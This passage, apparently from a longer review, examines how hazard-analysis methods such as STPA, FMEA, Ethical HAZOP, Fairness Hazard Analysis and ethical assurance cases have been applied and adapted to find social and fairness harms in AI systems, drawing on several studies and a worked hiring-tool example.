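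The study found what it did because Enbergs listed mistreatment of citizens and administrative exclusion first among the losses. Affected people could press for losses like these if they took part in the analysis, and Dobbe wants vulnerable communities to be included. But the parents and the managers might well have disagreed about which losses mattered most. STPA lets a team rank its losses but includes no method for settling such a disagreement.

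The method also makes it awkward to challenge a system's basic purpose. Leveson and Thomas say that a hazard should be a state that the system never needs to be in. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, even though flying can kill people, because preventing it would mean not building aircraft. By the same rule, "software assigns people a gender without asking" would not be a hazard of a gender classifier, because assigning genders is what it is for. Dobbe hopes that system safety can help people decide when not to use AI, and sometimes it could. If an employer finds that nobody can tell whether the tool underrates group B, the employer has a good reason not to buy it. But this works only when the system fails to meet a constraint that its owner has already accepted.

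### People are not a process to be controlled

Engineers developed these diagrams for systems such as aircraft and chemical plants, in which a controller acts on a process and reads its response. Enbergs found that public offices often work together as equals, with no clear chain of command, so the diagram grew wider instead of deeper and it was hard to say where the system ended. Rismani and colleagues similarly acknowledge that describing every relationship as control and feedback leaves little room for decisions that people reach together, or for the influence they have on one another.

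A control diagram describes citizens even less well. In it, a parent's appeal is feedback to the tax administration, like a temperature reading to a thermostat. But a parent who appeals is saying that the administration has no right to the money, and the administration owes them an answer. Nouws and Dobbe therefore had to add ideas from legal philosophy before they could treat arbitrary conduct as a hazard.

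Markets are difficult for a different reason: nobody is in charge of them. An analyst can add a box labelled "labour market regulator" at the top of the diagram, and it may be useful to see that no such regulator exists. But creating one takes legislation, and lawmakers may have good reasons to leave hiring decisions to employers.

The arrows also show little about power. An arrow from the vendor to the employer looks the same as one from the recruiter to the applicant, although the employer can choose another vendor and the applicant may badly need the job. Dobbe warns that system safety methods will always "redraw, solidify and impose power relationships", and thinks analysts should say so openly. If analysts draw officials above citizens because the office works that way today, they may come to regard the arrangement as part of the design.

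STPA tends to attribute harm to missing feedback or mistaken beliefs, but some harm has neither cause. After a case of people exploiting the Dutch benefits system, parliament demanded stricter checks. Enbergs reports that Frans Weekers, the state secretary for finance, is said to have warned that the good would suffer along with the bad, but then gave in. If so, at least one person near the top of the control structure had a fairly accurate process model. Politicians accepted the risk to innocent people, and a better diagram of the control structure would not necessarily have changed their minds.

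### How much work it takes

Leveson and Thomas describe STPA as much cheaper than the older methods, but the researchers who used it on AI found it demanding. Rismani and colleagues say it requires adequate expertise and time. Jatho and colleagues warn that a team can spend a long time moving between levels of detail, partly because a learned model has no ordinary specification to start from. Both accounts may be right, because an aircraft manufacturer has to analyse its designs anyway and can save money by choosing a more efficient method. For many AI developers, the alternative to STPA is no hazard analysis at all, so using it would add work.

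A thorough analysis can also produce more problems than an organisation can handle. Enbergs identified six main hazards and 27 more detailed ones, ranging from poor data to a suspicious attitude towards citizens. Addressing them would take so many changes that the thesis could not develop any in depth, and Enbergs expects the number of changes to put managers off too. In a short workshop to evaluate the proposals, participants preferred organisational changes to technical ones, but thought they would be hard to carry out.

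Enbergs advises analysts to concentrate on the part of the system they want to improve. For the ranking tool, a small team could begin with the recruiter, who has only two control actions and one source of feedback, and could probably finish in a few days. The team might well recommend the random interviews. But it would leave out the vendor that chose the training data and the regulator that could require a comparison of the groups. The main reason for preferring STPA to FMEA was that it includes such people and organisations.

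## What did trials on machine-learning products and interviews with practitioners find?

In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani and five co-authors applied both FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image demo, which produces pictures from a written description, or *prompt*. They analysed a typical demo rather than one company's product, and left both methods unchanged to see whether social and ethical harms would still turn up.

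### FMEA and STPA on an image generator

The researchers held workshops with 15 artists from six countries who already used such tools and interviewed eight people who developed, evaluated or managed the tools. Rismani then led six analyses, one FMEA and one STPA for each of three stages. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours, and three co-authors commented on the drafts.

| Stage | What it covers | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
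|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing | Filtering pictures and their captions to make a training set | 22 | 22 |
| Integration | Combining the model with filters that block prompts or pictures | 14 | 16 |
| Use | A film-maker uses the demo to make a storyboard for a client | 11 | 9 |

Each method produced 47 entries in total. These counts don't show which method is better, because the researchers did not try to make either list complete.

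For data processing, the FMEA followed six filtering steps that the developers of an existing model had published, such as removing sensitive records, adult images and non-English text. For each filter, the researchers considered whether it might do nothing, too little, too much or something unintended. By their count, 12 of the 22 failure modes had clear social or ethical implications. For example, if the filter misses adult images, the finished model may produce sexual pictures of people who never consented to them. The other ten concerned performance, such as a training set too small to produce good pictures.

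One failure mode was new, as far as the researchers knew. The filter that removes other languages may also remove English words that are new or that only some social groups use. New words often come from marginalised groups, so a model trained without them may not be able to draw what they describe, and artists from those groups may find the tool useless. This problem turned up in both the FMEA and the STPA.

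The same approach could help with the applicant-ranking tool. An engineer who asks what "read CV" might leave out could discover that the tool skips qualifications it does not recognise. If more people in group B have foreign qualifications, an ordinary reading error puts the group at a disadvantage.

Only STPA uncovered problems between teams. In its diagram of data processing, a "responsible ML" team sets the requirements for the filters and a product team builds them. If the requirements arrive too late, the product team can't include them, and the training set may be poor in quality, harmful and unrepresentative. The FMEA had listed the filters as its functions, so it had no row for late requirements.

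### Are the standard methods blind to social harm?

The trial weakens the claim that standard failure analysis falls short for social and ethical harms. The researchers used the ordinary steps, and more than half the failure modes in the first FMEA had social or ethical implications. But the language filter is an easier case than the hospital software that predicted cost, because a filter that deletes English words has malfunctioned. The trial shows that FMEA can trace a malfunction to a social harm, but it does not test whether FMEA can find harm when nothing has malfunctioned.

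Although the methods were standard, the researchers also started with much more information about social harm than an ordinary engineering team would have. Several of them study algorithmic harm, and some had helped to write the list of sociotechnical harms by Shelby and others. They presented that list to the artists and used what the artists told them in both analyses. However, none of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering, so experts in the methods might have found more.

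Nobody checked which harms the analyses had missed. The researchers compared their findings with the literature, but that comparison can only show whether a finding is new, not whether the list is complete. The paper mentions artists' concerns that developers train these models on their work and that the models threaten their livelihoods, but neither is among the six losses in the STPA (creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation). The analysis of data processing also left out how the pictures were obtained.

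The trial offers even less support for FMEA's scores. The researchers took their scales for severity, occurrence and detection from the car industry, and it is unclear what a severity of 7 would mean for an artist who cannot depict something from their own culture. They reported on the failure modes but not on whether the scores ranked them sensibly.

### What practitioners thought of the methods

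In the other main study, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022. All worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning: 11 as researchers, nine as analysts or advisers, eight as managers and two as engineers. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, with a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it with the participant for about ten minutes. The answers are therefore first impressions from people who were not experts in safety engineering.

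Most practitioners liked the structure of the two methods. Their own work relied on brainstorming, reading about similar technologies and designing new tests for each product. Four of the six companies had formal ethics reviews, but practitioners said that some teams use them more than others when they are optional. When the interviewer asked practitioners to apply the two methods to a system they knew, they had difficulty at almost every step.

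| Step | What they valued | What they found difficult |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA: functions | They could list a product's uses or the stages of its development | A large model does not divide into functions |
| FMEA: failure modes | They could name examples, such as a chatbot that responds worse to people from poorer postcodes | They doubted that they could find them all |
| FMEA: effects | The step makes a team think about consequences | It does not specify whether to protect the company, the users or society |
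| FMEA: causes and controls | Companies can often change the design | Researchers are still working out what causes social harms and how to control them |
| STPA: losses | The analysis starts with people and what they value | Somebody has to analyse those values in depth and give moral guidance |
| STPA: control diagram | A boundary keeps the list of problems manageable | It is hard to know where to put the boundary, especially for ecological harm |
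| STPA: unsafe control actions | The four standard types point to design choices | The step is most useful early, while those choices are still open |
| STPA: loss scenarios | The interviews left too little time to discuss this step | The possible causes have no obvious limit |

Likelihood was particularly hard to estimate. One research scientist said of future harms, "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely." Others asked how either method could work for a general-purpose model with no defined use. Practitioners also wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before they would explore it. This was reasonable, because there was very little evidence about its use on social harms.

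### Incentives, time and expertise

Many practitioners expected their own companies to be a bigger obstacle than the methods. Companies reward product teams for launching products and research teams for publishing papers, so a review that delays either is unwelcome. The people who find a harm often have no authority to get it fixed. One programme manager described teams that had to decide for themselves how much fairness was enough, and worried, "If I'm wrong, am I liable?"

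Practitioners also had little time. A research manager described having one month to build a data set for testing a product. The people who understand a possible harm best often work outside the project, and it takes time to find them and explain the system to them. One product manager thought the two methods were so different from the existing engineering culture that companies would need to hire "an entirely new type of person".

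Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, had already heard similar complaints from a smaller group. They approached 37 people and interviewed eight: four from industry, three consultants and a university instructor. They had expected more people to agree because of their personal connections, and suspected that people were wary of discussing risks that someone might be liable for. Two participants asked to see the questions in advance.

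That caution may explain their finding that some organisations avoid looking for hazards so that nobody can blame them later. A hazard table records what a company knew. If an employer writes "tool ranks group B too low" and then does nothing, a rejected applicant's lawyer could use the table as evidence. An employer that never looks has no such record, so a voluntary system can reward companies for not looking. Consistent with this, the interviewees said that formal hazard analysis takes place mainly in regulated industries such as aerospace and finance.

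Other obstacles were more mundane. Teams tracked hazards in spreadsheets, and one company knew of better software but would not pay for it. One team usually left a designer out of its discussions of hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title". Another company paid a bonus to employees who had reported a possible failure if it later occurred, so an employee whose warning prevented the failure got no bonus. Only one of the eight described a formal process that the company tracked. Slides from later in the project, when Martelaro and colleagues had completed 11 interviews and received nine survey responses, list much the same difficulties.

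Neither study can show how common these problems are. The researchers recruited people largely through their own contacts, and most participants already cared about risk, so the average software company may well do less about it. Both studies describe the industry as it was by 2022.

The complaint about time deserves some scepticism, since 10 to 12 hours for an analysis is not much for a product that may reach millions of people. But that figure excludes the workshops, the interviews and the work of fixing whatever the analysis finds. One of Martelaro's interviewees also pointed out that a system has changed by the time a team finishes reviewing it, so the review has to start again.

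One could argue that these are faults of companies, not of FMEA or STPA. Rismani and colleagues largely agree, because they expect the organisational problems to persist whichever framework a company chooses. Still, a method that takes less time and training would be easier to adopt, and researchers have since tried to produce one.

### Using language models to find hazards

Rismani's next step was the PHASE guideline, but its image-generator example draws on earlier evidence. Rismani and colleagues again report eight interviews and 15 workshop participants, and list the same six losses as the 2023 trial.

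In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) propose using a language model for much of the work. They demonstrate this on an assistant that recommends hiking trails. With help from OpenAI's GPT-4o, they listed 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Finding hazards for all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The model then merged similar hazards under human supervision until 50 remained. The researchers say they would not have anticipated one of these, that the assistant might send people to ecologically sensitive areas or onto trails in dangerous conditions.

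This addresses the work of writing a list, but somebody still has to read it. Reading 1,159 hazards at one minute each would take more than 19 hours, longer than any of the six analyses of the image generator took. Merging hazards saves time but can hide an unusual harm within a broader entry.

Choosing which hazards to address is even harder. Hong and colleagues designed controls for only three of the 50 hazards, and the dangerous trails were not among them. The three were poor personalisation, the lack of a monitoring dashboard, and the lack of a way for users to withdraw consent. They praise the model's suggestion to let users connect their social media or fitness accounts, which might improve the recommendations but would also increase the amount of personal data that needs protecting.

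Hong and colleagues warn against relying too much on the model and want developers to judge how serious each hazard is. They also worry that developers without safety training may do a more superficial analysis. Their position paper does not measure how many hazards the model missed.

### How complete and how biased are the lists?

Early results on physical systems were mixed. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT for STPA on automatic emergency brakes and a system for managing electricity demand. ChatGPT was not reliable enough without human intervention. It could outperform human experts when its use was carefully designed, though its results tended to be more conservative and less comprehensive. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) report high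 accuracy for their free software, which they tested on STPA models built by engineers and researchers. But agreement with existing analyses does not show whether a language model would find what the engineers had overlooked.

The most direct test of bias covered social harms but did not use STPA or FMEA. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, gave language models descriptions of AI systems and asked for a negative effect of each. They compared instruction-following models, including GPT-4, with models they had trained further on harms reported in the news. GPT-4's answers were of good quality. But the instruction-following models missed whole categories of harm that the news-trained models identified, even though one of the news-trained models was far smaller than GPT-4.

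A team that used GPT-4 alone might therefore have received a convincing list with a systematic gap. However, the test prompt asked for a single effect in one sentence, so the results show what a model tends to mention first, not everything it could list. The news is also an imperfect standard for completeness, because the articles came from 30 countries but were all in English, and journalists have their own habits about which harms to report.

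In a more recent study, *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) used language models for an actual FMEA of software that plans radiotherapy automatically. The software outlines organs and tumours on a scan and proposes a treatment, which hospital staff then check. Experts had already analysed the software twice, and the second analysis alone had listed 290 failure modes. Team members asked four language models for more and received 190 suggestions. After removing duplicates and vague or irrelevant suggestions, they kept 79 new failure modes.

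The experts gave the highest scores to three failures of responsibility: staff skip a quality check because they assume the software has done it (RPN 360), everyone leaves the responsibility to someone else (256), and nobody is assigned to check the outlines (192). Users at two South African centres found these risks plausible but had safeguards against them. An FMEA can therefore cover who does which job, but none of the ten highest-scoring failure modes concerns whether a patient can get an explanation or challenge a decision.

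Software output that is biased for specific ethnic groups was fourth on the list. The experts rated it 5 for severity, 7 for occurrence and 3 for detection, which gives an RPN of 105. The models had helped to find this possible form of discrimination, but its score fell below the study's high-risk threshold of 125.

The language models' scores would not have been a good substitute for the experts'. The models' average RPN was 110, compared with 36 for the experts, mainly because the models rated failures as more severe and harder to detect. They also ranked the failures differently. Nair and colleagues measured agreement with a concordance index, which is roughly the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order. The index was 0.53, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0.5 is what chance would produce. Agreement was therefore barely better than chance, though Nair and colleagues call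 it modest. They aimed to add to the experts' lists, so they did not measure how many of the 290 earlier failure modes the models could have found by themselves.

In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to the kind of tool that automates it. Such a tool may cite a safety standard that does not exist, write a requirement too vague to test, or keep no record of which prompt produced which result. They built a tool with safeguards against these faults, then had language models use it to analyse its own design. A strong pair of models recovered 18 of the 21 principles that guide the tool's analyses and all eight that govern its records and checks. A weaker pair recovered 12 and three, respectively. Results from GPT-4 or the 2023 version of ChatGPT may therefore underestimate what current models can do.

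Tetteh and colleagues also address completeness. For every control action, their tool creates a space for each of the four ways it could be unsafe, and the model must either fill the space or explain why that type does not apply. This prevents the model from skipping a question, but the model also writes the list of losses and the control structure that the tool uses to create the spaces. If the model left the vendor out of its description of the applicant-ranking tool, it could fill every space for the employer and the recruiter without being asked who chose the training data.

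## How have the methods been adapted for fairness and ethics?

Some researchers have changed the methods so that a team has to consider fairness or ethics, no matter who fills in the table. PHASE does this for STPA. Others have adapted FMEA, HAZOP, preliminary hazard analysis, or the written arguments that engineers use to justify calling a system safe.

### FMEA inside an audit

The smallest change leaves FMEA as it is and adds steps around it. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) propose an internal audit, in which a company examines its own AI system while developing it. The audit's five stages are scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. According to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, the auditors begin by reviewing why the company wants the system and which values should guide it. FMEA starts in the mapping stage,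 when the auditors also interview people close to the development and decide which risks to deal with first.

This order could help a team spot a badly chosen function. If auditors of the hospital software had just written down that the programme was for the sickest patients, they would have had good reason to question the function "predict cost".

Raji and colleagues explain the audit with an imaginary consultancy and its clients, which makes the steps clear but cannot show what real auditors would find. The audit is also too slow to appeal to a team with one month to build a data set for testing its product. Wenink's summary of the paper, *SMACTR*, quotes its warning that auditing is "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

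Using FMEA within an audit does not remove its limits. In *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) collected good practices from 205 academic sources and 69 others, such as company websites. They include FMEA, but warn that it relies on experts' judgement and cannot detect complex ethical failures of a whole system. CSIRO, the Australian research agency where they work, still suggests FMEA to project managers in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, because developers often discover ethical problems only in the later stages, through extensive simulation and testing.

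### FMEA with fairness in the ratings

*FMEA-AI* (Li and Chignell, 2022) changes how failures are rated. The team still lists failure modes and rates the likelihood and severity of each, but must also name the groups each failure affects. This prevents the team from averaging over all applicants, which would hide group B's loss of 14 interviews because group A gained 14. However, the team would have to count applicants as users of the ranking tool, even though a recruiter operates it.

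Li and Chignell also give the team a definition of fairness, the *proportional satisfaction of claims*, to use when it works out likelihood and severity. The idea comes from moral philosophy. People can have a claim to something, such as a medicine or an interview, and some claims are stronger than others. A distribution is fair if it satisfies claims in proportion to their strength. Two equally qualified applicants have equal claims to an interview, so a tool that regularly prefers one of them is unfair even if the employer is happy with the result.

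With this definition, a team can base a severity rating on a measured shortfall instead of a sense of how annoyed someone will be. Li and Chignell add that testing could sometimes show with high certainty how a system distributes a good, so the team would not have to guess the likelihood.

Applying the definition takes a judgement about who has a claim, although they describe it as objective. In the earlier example with 100 applicants from each group, the tool selected 48 of the 60 qualified applicants from group A and 24 of the 30 from group B. If only qualified people have a claim, the tool satisfied 80% of the claims in each group and was fair. If everyone who applied has an equal claim, it satisfied 64% in group A and 32% in group B. FMEA-AI helps a team state which view it takes, so that readers can challenge it. The disagreement is then about claims rather than fairness measures, which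 may make it easier to discuss but not necessarily to settle.

Vyhmeister and Castane (2024), in *TAI-PRM*, object that earlier work on FMEA for trustworthy AI had limited success and dealt with only one requirement, such as fairness. Their version, which they developed for manufacturers, has 11 families of failure: robustness, safety, transparency, accountability, social well-being, environmental well-being, human oversight, privacy, data governance, bias, and conflict with users' values. For each failure, the team also looks for what drives it, which may be physical equipment, the people involved, data, the user interface or the algorithm. A team that works through all 11 families is at least less likely to forget accountability. (Rismani had also proposed a "social FMEA", in the 2022 talk *How Do AI Systems "break" Socially and Ethically*.)

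Vyhmeister and Castane used their framework in a European project with several manufacturers. The project identified failure modes and made them available for other companies to reuse. The framework has been used more in practice than most adaptations, but a factory is a favourable setting because its managers already use risk management and the people affected are often its own employees.

The framework keeps the RPN, including the flaws that come from multiplying ranks, and adds a global score for each component. This score is the average of the component's RPNs, weighted by each failure mode's share of the conditions that can cause a failure. Suppose nine conditions can make a CV unreadable to the ranking tool, a failure mode with an RPN of 60, and one condition can make the tool rank group B too low, a failure mode with an RPN of 810. The global score is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 810 = 135. The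 average largely hides the bias, which is the more serious problem, because bias has fewer possible causes than unreadable CVs and so gets less weight.

### HAZOP for what people expect

A HAZOP team looks for departures from the designers' intentions, so it can miss a harm that the designers intended or never considered. In *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, Menon and Rainer (2025) describe Ethical HAZOP, which keeps the guide words and the group discussion but compares the system with what its users and other affected people expect. The team applies the guide words EARLY, LATE, NEVER, AS WELL AS, REVERSE, MORE, LESS and OPPOSITE to the system's functions and to characteristics such as its appearance or how much it does without human control.

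For the applicant-ranking tool, some of the results might look like this.

| Guide word | What applicants expect | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| NEVER | The employer explains a rejection | No explanation arrives |
| LATE | The employer answers a complaint while the job is open | The answer comes after somebody else has started |
| MORE (autonomy) | A recruiter reads every CV | The tool rules out most applicants and no recruiter sees them |
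| AS WELL AS | The employer uses the CV to fill this job | The vendor also uses it to train its next model |

None of these requires a malfunction. The first two concern reasons and remedies, which are hard to record in an ordinary FMEA. An Ethical HAZOP of Robodebt could have started from a recipient's expectation that a truthful report would not lead to a debt.

Menon and Rainer were partly responding to the 2023 edition of the British robot-ethics standard BS 8611. The standard extends the safety engineer's idea of a hazard to ethical harm, and lists hazards that may arise with assistive robots, including deception, addiction to the robot, misplaced trust in it, and a tendency to treat it as human. Menon and Rainer also cite the standard for the view that people may suffer ethical harm merely from believing a system is biased, which is why their analysis starts from expectations. The list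 gives a team a starting point, but Menon and Rainer say that it offers little information on how its hazards apply to other kinds of system, and a team without a method for finding further hazards may stop at the end of the list.

They found few such methods. One is an ethical risk assessment by Winfield and colleagues (2022), who worked through the hazards of an imaginary smart toy resembling a Furby, the furry talking robot. An imaginary toy is a good way to demonstrate a procedure, but nobody could compare the predicted hazards with real ones because the toy was never used.

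Menon and Rainer tried Ethical HAZOP on a real robot, Ari, which can move around, has a touch screen and directs its gaze at people. Five participants with backgrounds in ethics, safety, architecture and the analysis of stories met in a house at the University of Hertfordshire used for robot research. With the guide word MORE, they identified the hazards of loss of privacy, lack of informed consent, dehumanisation, robot addiction and erosion of confidence. With OPPOSITE, alone or combined with autonomy, they identified hazards including loss of trust, deception and disrespect for cultural diversity.

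Menon and Rainer report that two of the hazards the group found, the erosion of confidence and a lack of *associative control*, are missing from standard lists. A user lacks associative control when the robot's involvement changes what an activity brings to mind. For example, a woman who has always thought of her late husband while making tea might now think of the robot that reminds her to do it. An engineer checking that the robot gives its reminder on time would have no reason to record this.

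The participants thought they would have missed several hazards without the method, and valued the discussion after each guide word most. But there was no comparison group, so it is unclear what five similar people would have found by simply discussing the robot for the same length of time. The participants also ran out of time before trying every combination. Menon and Rainer had not finished analysing a second workshop, held with school students.

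They had also tested a related method, in which writers apply guide words to the plot, characters and style of a story. Eleven people took part in two workshops in Belfast, and most found that it helped their creativity. This supports the claim that guide words get people talking, but it is little evidence that they help people find hazards. The two methods share an origin, and Ethical HAZOP's table still defines REVERSE as the opposite of what "the writer" intended. It is unclear how that differs from OPPOSITE.

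The most serious difficulty is that expectations can be unjust. An applicant from group B who has been rejected twenty times may expect another rejection, so the next one would not count as a deviation. An applicant from group A may expect an advantage and feel wronged when it disappears. Ethical HAZOP makes such expectations explicit, but the team still has to decide which ones the employer ought to meet. The team also has to find out what people expect, which is difficult if those affected are not involved in the analysis or do not know that the tool exists.

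### Fairness Hazard Analysis

Preliminary hazard analysis, which already starts from harm to people, needs the least change. In *Fairness as a First-Class Requirement*, Broccia, Lelii and colleagues adapted it into Fairness Hazard Analysis and tried the new method on an invented hiring process. In August 2026 the follow-up study, *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, refined the method and applied it to recruitment at two real organisations. The method has four steps, which the team repeats when the process changes.

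1. *Define the process.* Draw the activities and decisions, who or what carries them out, and what information passes between them.
2. *Identify hazards.* At each step, look for ways in which people could receive unfair treatment. Possible sources include unrepresentative data, badly chosen requirements and the prejudices of the people involved.
3. *Assess each hazard.* Describe its consequences and how it could affect later decisions, then rate its impact and likelihood.
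4. *Plan mitigations.* Change the process so that it prevents the unfairness, detects it or makes up for it.

The impact scale has five levels. "None" means that a difference in treatment is intentional and justified. "Low" is minor unfairness to a few people, "moderate" may put some people or groups at a disadvantage, and "high" may substantially affect their treatment or opportunities. "Critical" means structural unfairness that may break the law or violate ethical principles. A risk matrix combines these levels with four levels of likelihood.

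| Likelihood | No impact | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact | Critical impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | None | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Possible | None | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Likely | None | Medium | Medium-high | High | High |
| Systemic | None | Medium | High | Critical | Critical |

The most useful addition is "systemic", which means that the hazard is part of the rules or structure of the process and will recur until somebody changes them. A team can rate a biased ranking rule as systemic instead of having to choose between one failure per hiring round and one per 28 applications.

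Other parts of the matrix are less convincing. Raising the impact from high to critical changes the risk level only when the likelihood is "possible". At the other three levels of likelihood, a critical hazard, which may break the law, gets the same risk level as a high-impact one that doesn't. The two scales also overlap, because structural unfairness defines the top of one and a structural cause defines the top of the other. The invented hiring example rated a hazard of moderate impact and possible likelihood as medium-high, but the published matrix gives medium. Broccia and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no detailed guidance on choosing the levels and have not tested whether the ratings are reliable.

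### Recording a justified difference

Every selection process treats people differently, and some of the differences are reasonable. When a team finds a reasonable difference, it records the difference with the impact level "none", assigns it no risk and plans no mitigation. Others can then see that the team considered the difference and can disagree with its judgment.

In the invented example, software extracts information from CVs, an AI system ranks the applicants, a recruiter decides whom to interview, and a log records the decisions. Three of the researchers found eight hazards. One was that the software might treat a career break for maternity leave as a lack of experience. Another was that the ranking favoured applicants from prestigious universities. The researchers rated this hazard as "likely" but its impact as "none", because the employer wanted such applicants.

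The result depends heavily on who fills in the row. An employer may well prefer graduates of prestigious universities, but that does not make the preference fair, since people from poorer families may have had less chance of attending one. Recording the choice makes it visible, which is better than leaving it inside a model. But once the team has written "none", the matrix removes the hazard from the list of things to fix, however often it occurs.

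### What did twelve academics think of it?

Broccia and colleagues presented the method and the invented example to twelve academics, in two focus groups of six that each lasted about two hours. Seven of the twelve had little or no expertise in fairness. The participants found the steps clear and liked being able to consider people and procedures as well as the AI system. They also identified the main gaps. One said that judging likelihood and impact was subjective and needed calibration, and another asked, "But how do we detect biases we don't know about?" The participants suggested adding checklists and worked examples, and stating explicitly which idea of fairness the team was using.

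The participants were responding to a presentation and did not carry out an analysis themselves. All of them worked at universities, and a recruiter might have asked different questions.

### Recruitment at two organisations

The follow-up study is a stronger test. It examined recruitment at a machinery manufacturer with about 2,000 employees and at a school of a Swiss university with about 150. The researchers interviewed a director from the manufacturer and two human resources specialists from the school, drew a diagram of each recruitment process and asked them to correct the description. Two researchers then looked for hazards separately, compared their results, and presented the hazards and possible mitigations to the interviewees.

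They found 15 hazards at the manufacturer and 14 at the school. These affected about 12 activities and decisions in each process, or about 27% of the 45 in the manufacturer's diagram and 17% of the 70 in the school's. The manufacturer's percentage is higher because its diagram is smaller, not because it was less fair.

The hazards fall into 11 categories, eight of which occurred at both organisations:

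- nobody is responsible for checking that the process is followed
- some people have better access to vacancies, for example through internal appointments
- a job description excludes people or suits a favoured candidate
- text or interview questions written by AI contain stereotypes or irrelevant criteria
- some candidates have useful information that others lack
- assessors prefer people who seem familiar, or rely on vague impressions
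- interviews and ratings follow no common standard
- tiredness or the order of candidates affects the result

Differences in how CVs look were another hazard for the manufacturer. The school's own hazards were that the people who define a new professorship may favour their own subject and that senior or forceful members may dominate a committee.

Only four of the 29 hazards involve AI. One of these is new. If the school uses a language model to write interview questions, candidates who prepare with the same model may find the questions familiar. People reviewed the applications at both organisations, so the study tested Fairness Hazard Analysis on human recruitment with some help from AI, not on a learned model that ranks applicants.

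The two researchers' separate lists give a rough idea of how complete the analysis was. The total number of hazards can be estimated from the overlap between the lists, just as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from the overlap between two catches. At the manufacturer, one researcher found 9 hazards and the other 13, with 7 in common, so the estimated total is 9 × 13 / 7 ≈ 17, compared with the 15 they found together. At the school, they found 9 and 11, with 6 in common, which also gives about 17 (9 × 11 / 6), compared with 14. The calculation assumes that the searches were independent and that every hazard was equally easy to find. But both researchers knew the analysis method well and worked from the same diagram, so they could easily have overlooked the same things, and the true totals are probably higher.

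### Which hazards and mitigations did the organisations accept?

The manufacturer's director accepted most of the hazards as realistic and thought no important ones were missing. She considered most of the mitigations feasible, including independent reviews, explicit criteria and checks for conflicts of interest. But she rejected a standard application form, which would stop the look of a CV from influencing the reader, as too impersonal and a burden on candidates, even though she called the hazard "super realistic". The researchers had proposed much the same remedy in the invented example, where no employer was involved who could object to it.

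The school's specialists made more corrections. They rejected the claim that nobody oversaw the process, because one of them was in charge of appointing professors and could withhold approval. Several of the proposed mitigations already existed, at least in part. The specialists liked the idea of having committee members write down their assessments before a discussion, so that quieter people would have a say. They also pointed out a hazard the researchers had missed, in the informal arrangements people make outside the official procedure. Nobody could have marked that hazard on the diagram, because it showed only the official procedure.

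The difference between the organisations may partly reflect how long the researchers spent with each. The feedback session lasted two hours at the school but 30 minutes at the manufacturer, or two minutes for each hazard and its mitigation. With more time, the manufacturer's director might also have found something missing.

Researchers did the analysis at both organisations, and one of the two had led the development of the method. The study therefore shows that experts in Fairness Hazard Analysis can produce a list that employers recognise, but not that employers could do so without them. Broccia and colleagues now recommend involving staff in every step. Candidates took no part, although they were the people the process could treat unfairly. Their absence mattered when the director argued that an introverted applicant is simply not qualified if the job description asks for an extrovert.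 That difference in treatment could be justified, but an introvert who has done the same job well elsewhere might have disputed it.

The researchers proposed mitigations for every hazard, whatever its rating, so the risk matrix did not affect their recommendations. Nobody has tested in practice whether the mitigations make recruitment fairer.

### Arguing that a system is acceptable

Besides listing hazards, safety engineers may have to write an *assurance case* before an aircraft or a nuclear plant can operate. This is a structured argument, based on evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. Porter and colleagues (2023) keep this structure but argue instead that using a particular AI system in a particular setting is ethically acceptable.

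Their pattern divides the argument among four principles: the system should do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy and be just. Justice concerns how the benefits and risks are shared among everyone affected. Transparency supports all four principles, since nobody can judge an argument without access to the evidence.

For the ranking tool, one claim might be that the model does not underrate group B. As evidence, the vendor could say that it removed names and gender from the training data. Stating the evidence next to the claim makes it easy to see that the evidence is weak, because a model can still infer group membership from schools, hobbies or gaps in employment. A comparison of how the model ranks equally qualified applicants from different groups would support the claim much better. In an FMEA, a team might list the removal of names as a control and lower a rating without having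 to explain why that control should work.

Porter and colleagues demonstrated the pattern on an imaginary driverless taxi service. Other researchers have since built an ethical assurance case for a more realistic system, software that helps doctors predict which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. One concern is discrimination against particular groups of patients. The researchers added an open-source tool and a map of fairness considerations to let more people take part in the reasoning.

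An assurance case can only address harms that the earlier search for hazards identified. The organisation that wants to use the system usually writes the case, as it does an impact assessment, and starts from the conclusion it hopes to reach. A clear structure makes the argument easier to challenge, but only if the organisation shows it to somebody who has a reason to challenge it. The pattern also does not specify how unequal the benefits and risks may be before the system becomes unacceptable.

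### Fairness Hazard Analysis of one step in the ranking tool

Suppose the employer applies Fairness Hazard Analysis to the step "score applicant". The team first describes the step, in which a model trained on past hiring decisions scores each CV and the recruiter invites the 176 highest-scoring applicants. The only existing check compares the model's predictions with those past decisions. The team then identifies four differences in treatment and gives them these ratings, which are invented for this example.

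| What affects the score | Impact | Likelihood | Risk | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past managers favoured group A, and the model learned to do the same | High | Systemic | Critical | Replace the managers' decisions in the training data with ratings from several recruiters who do not know the applicants' groups |
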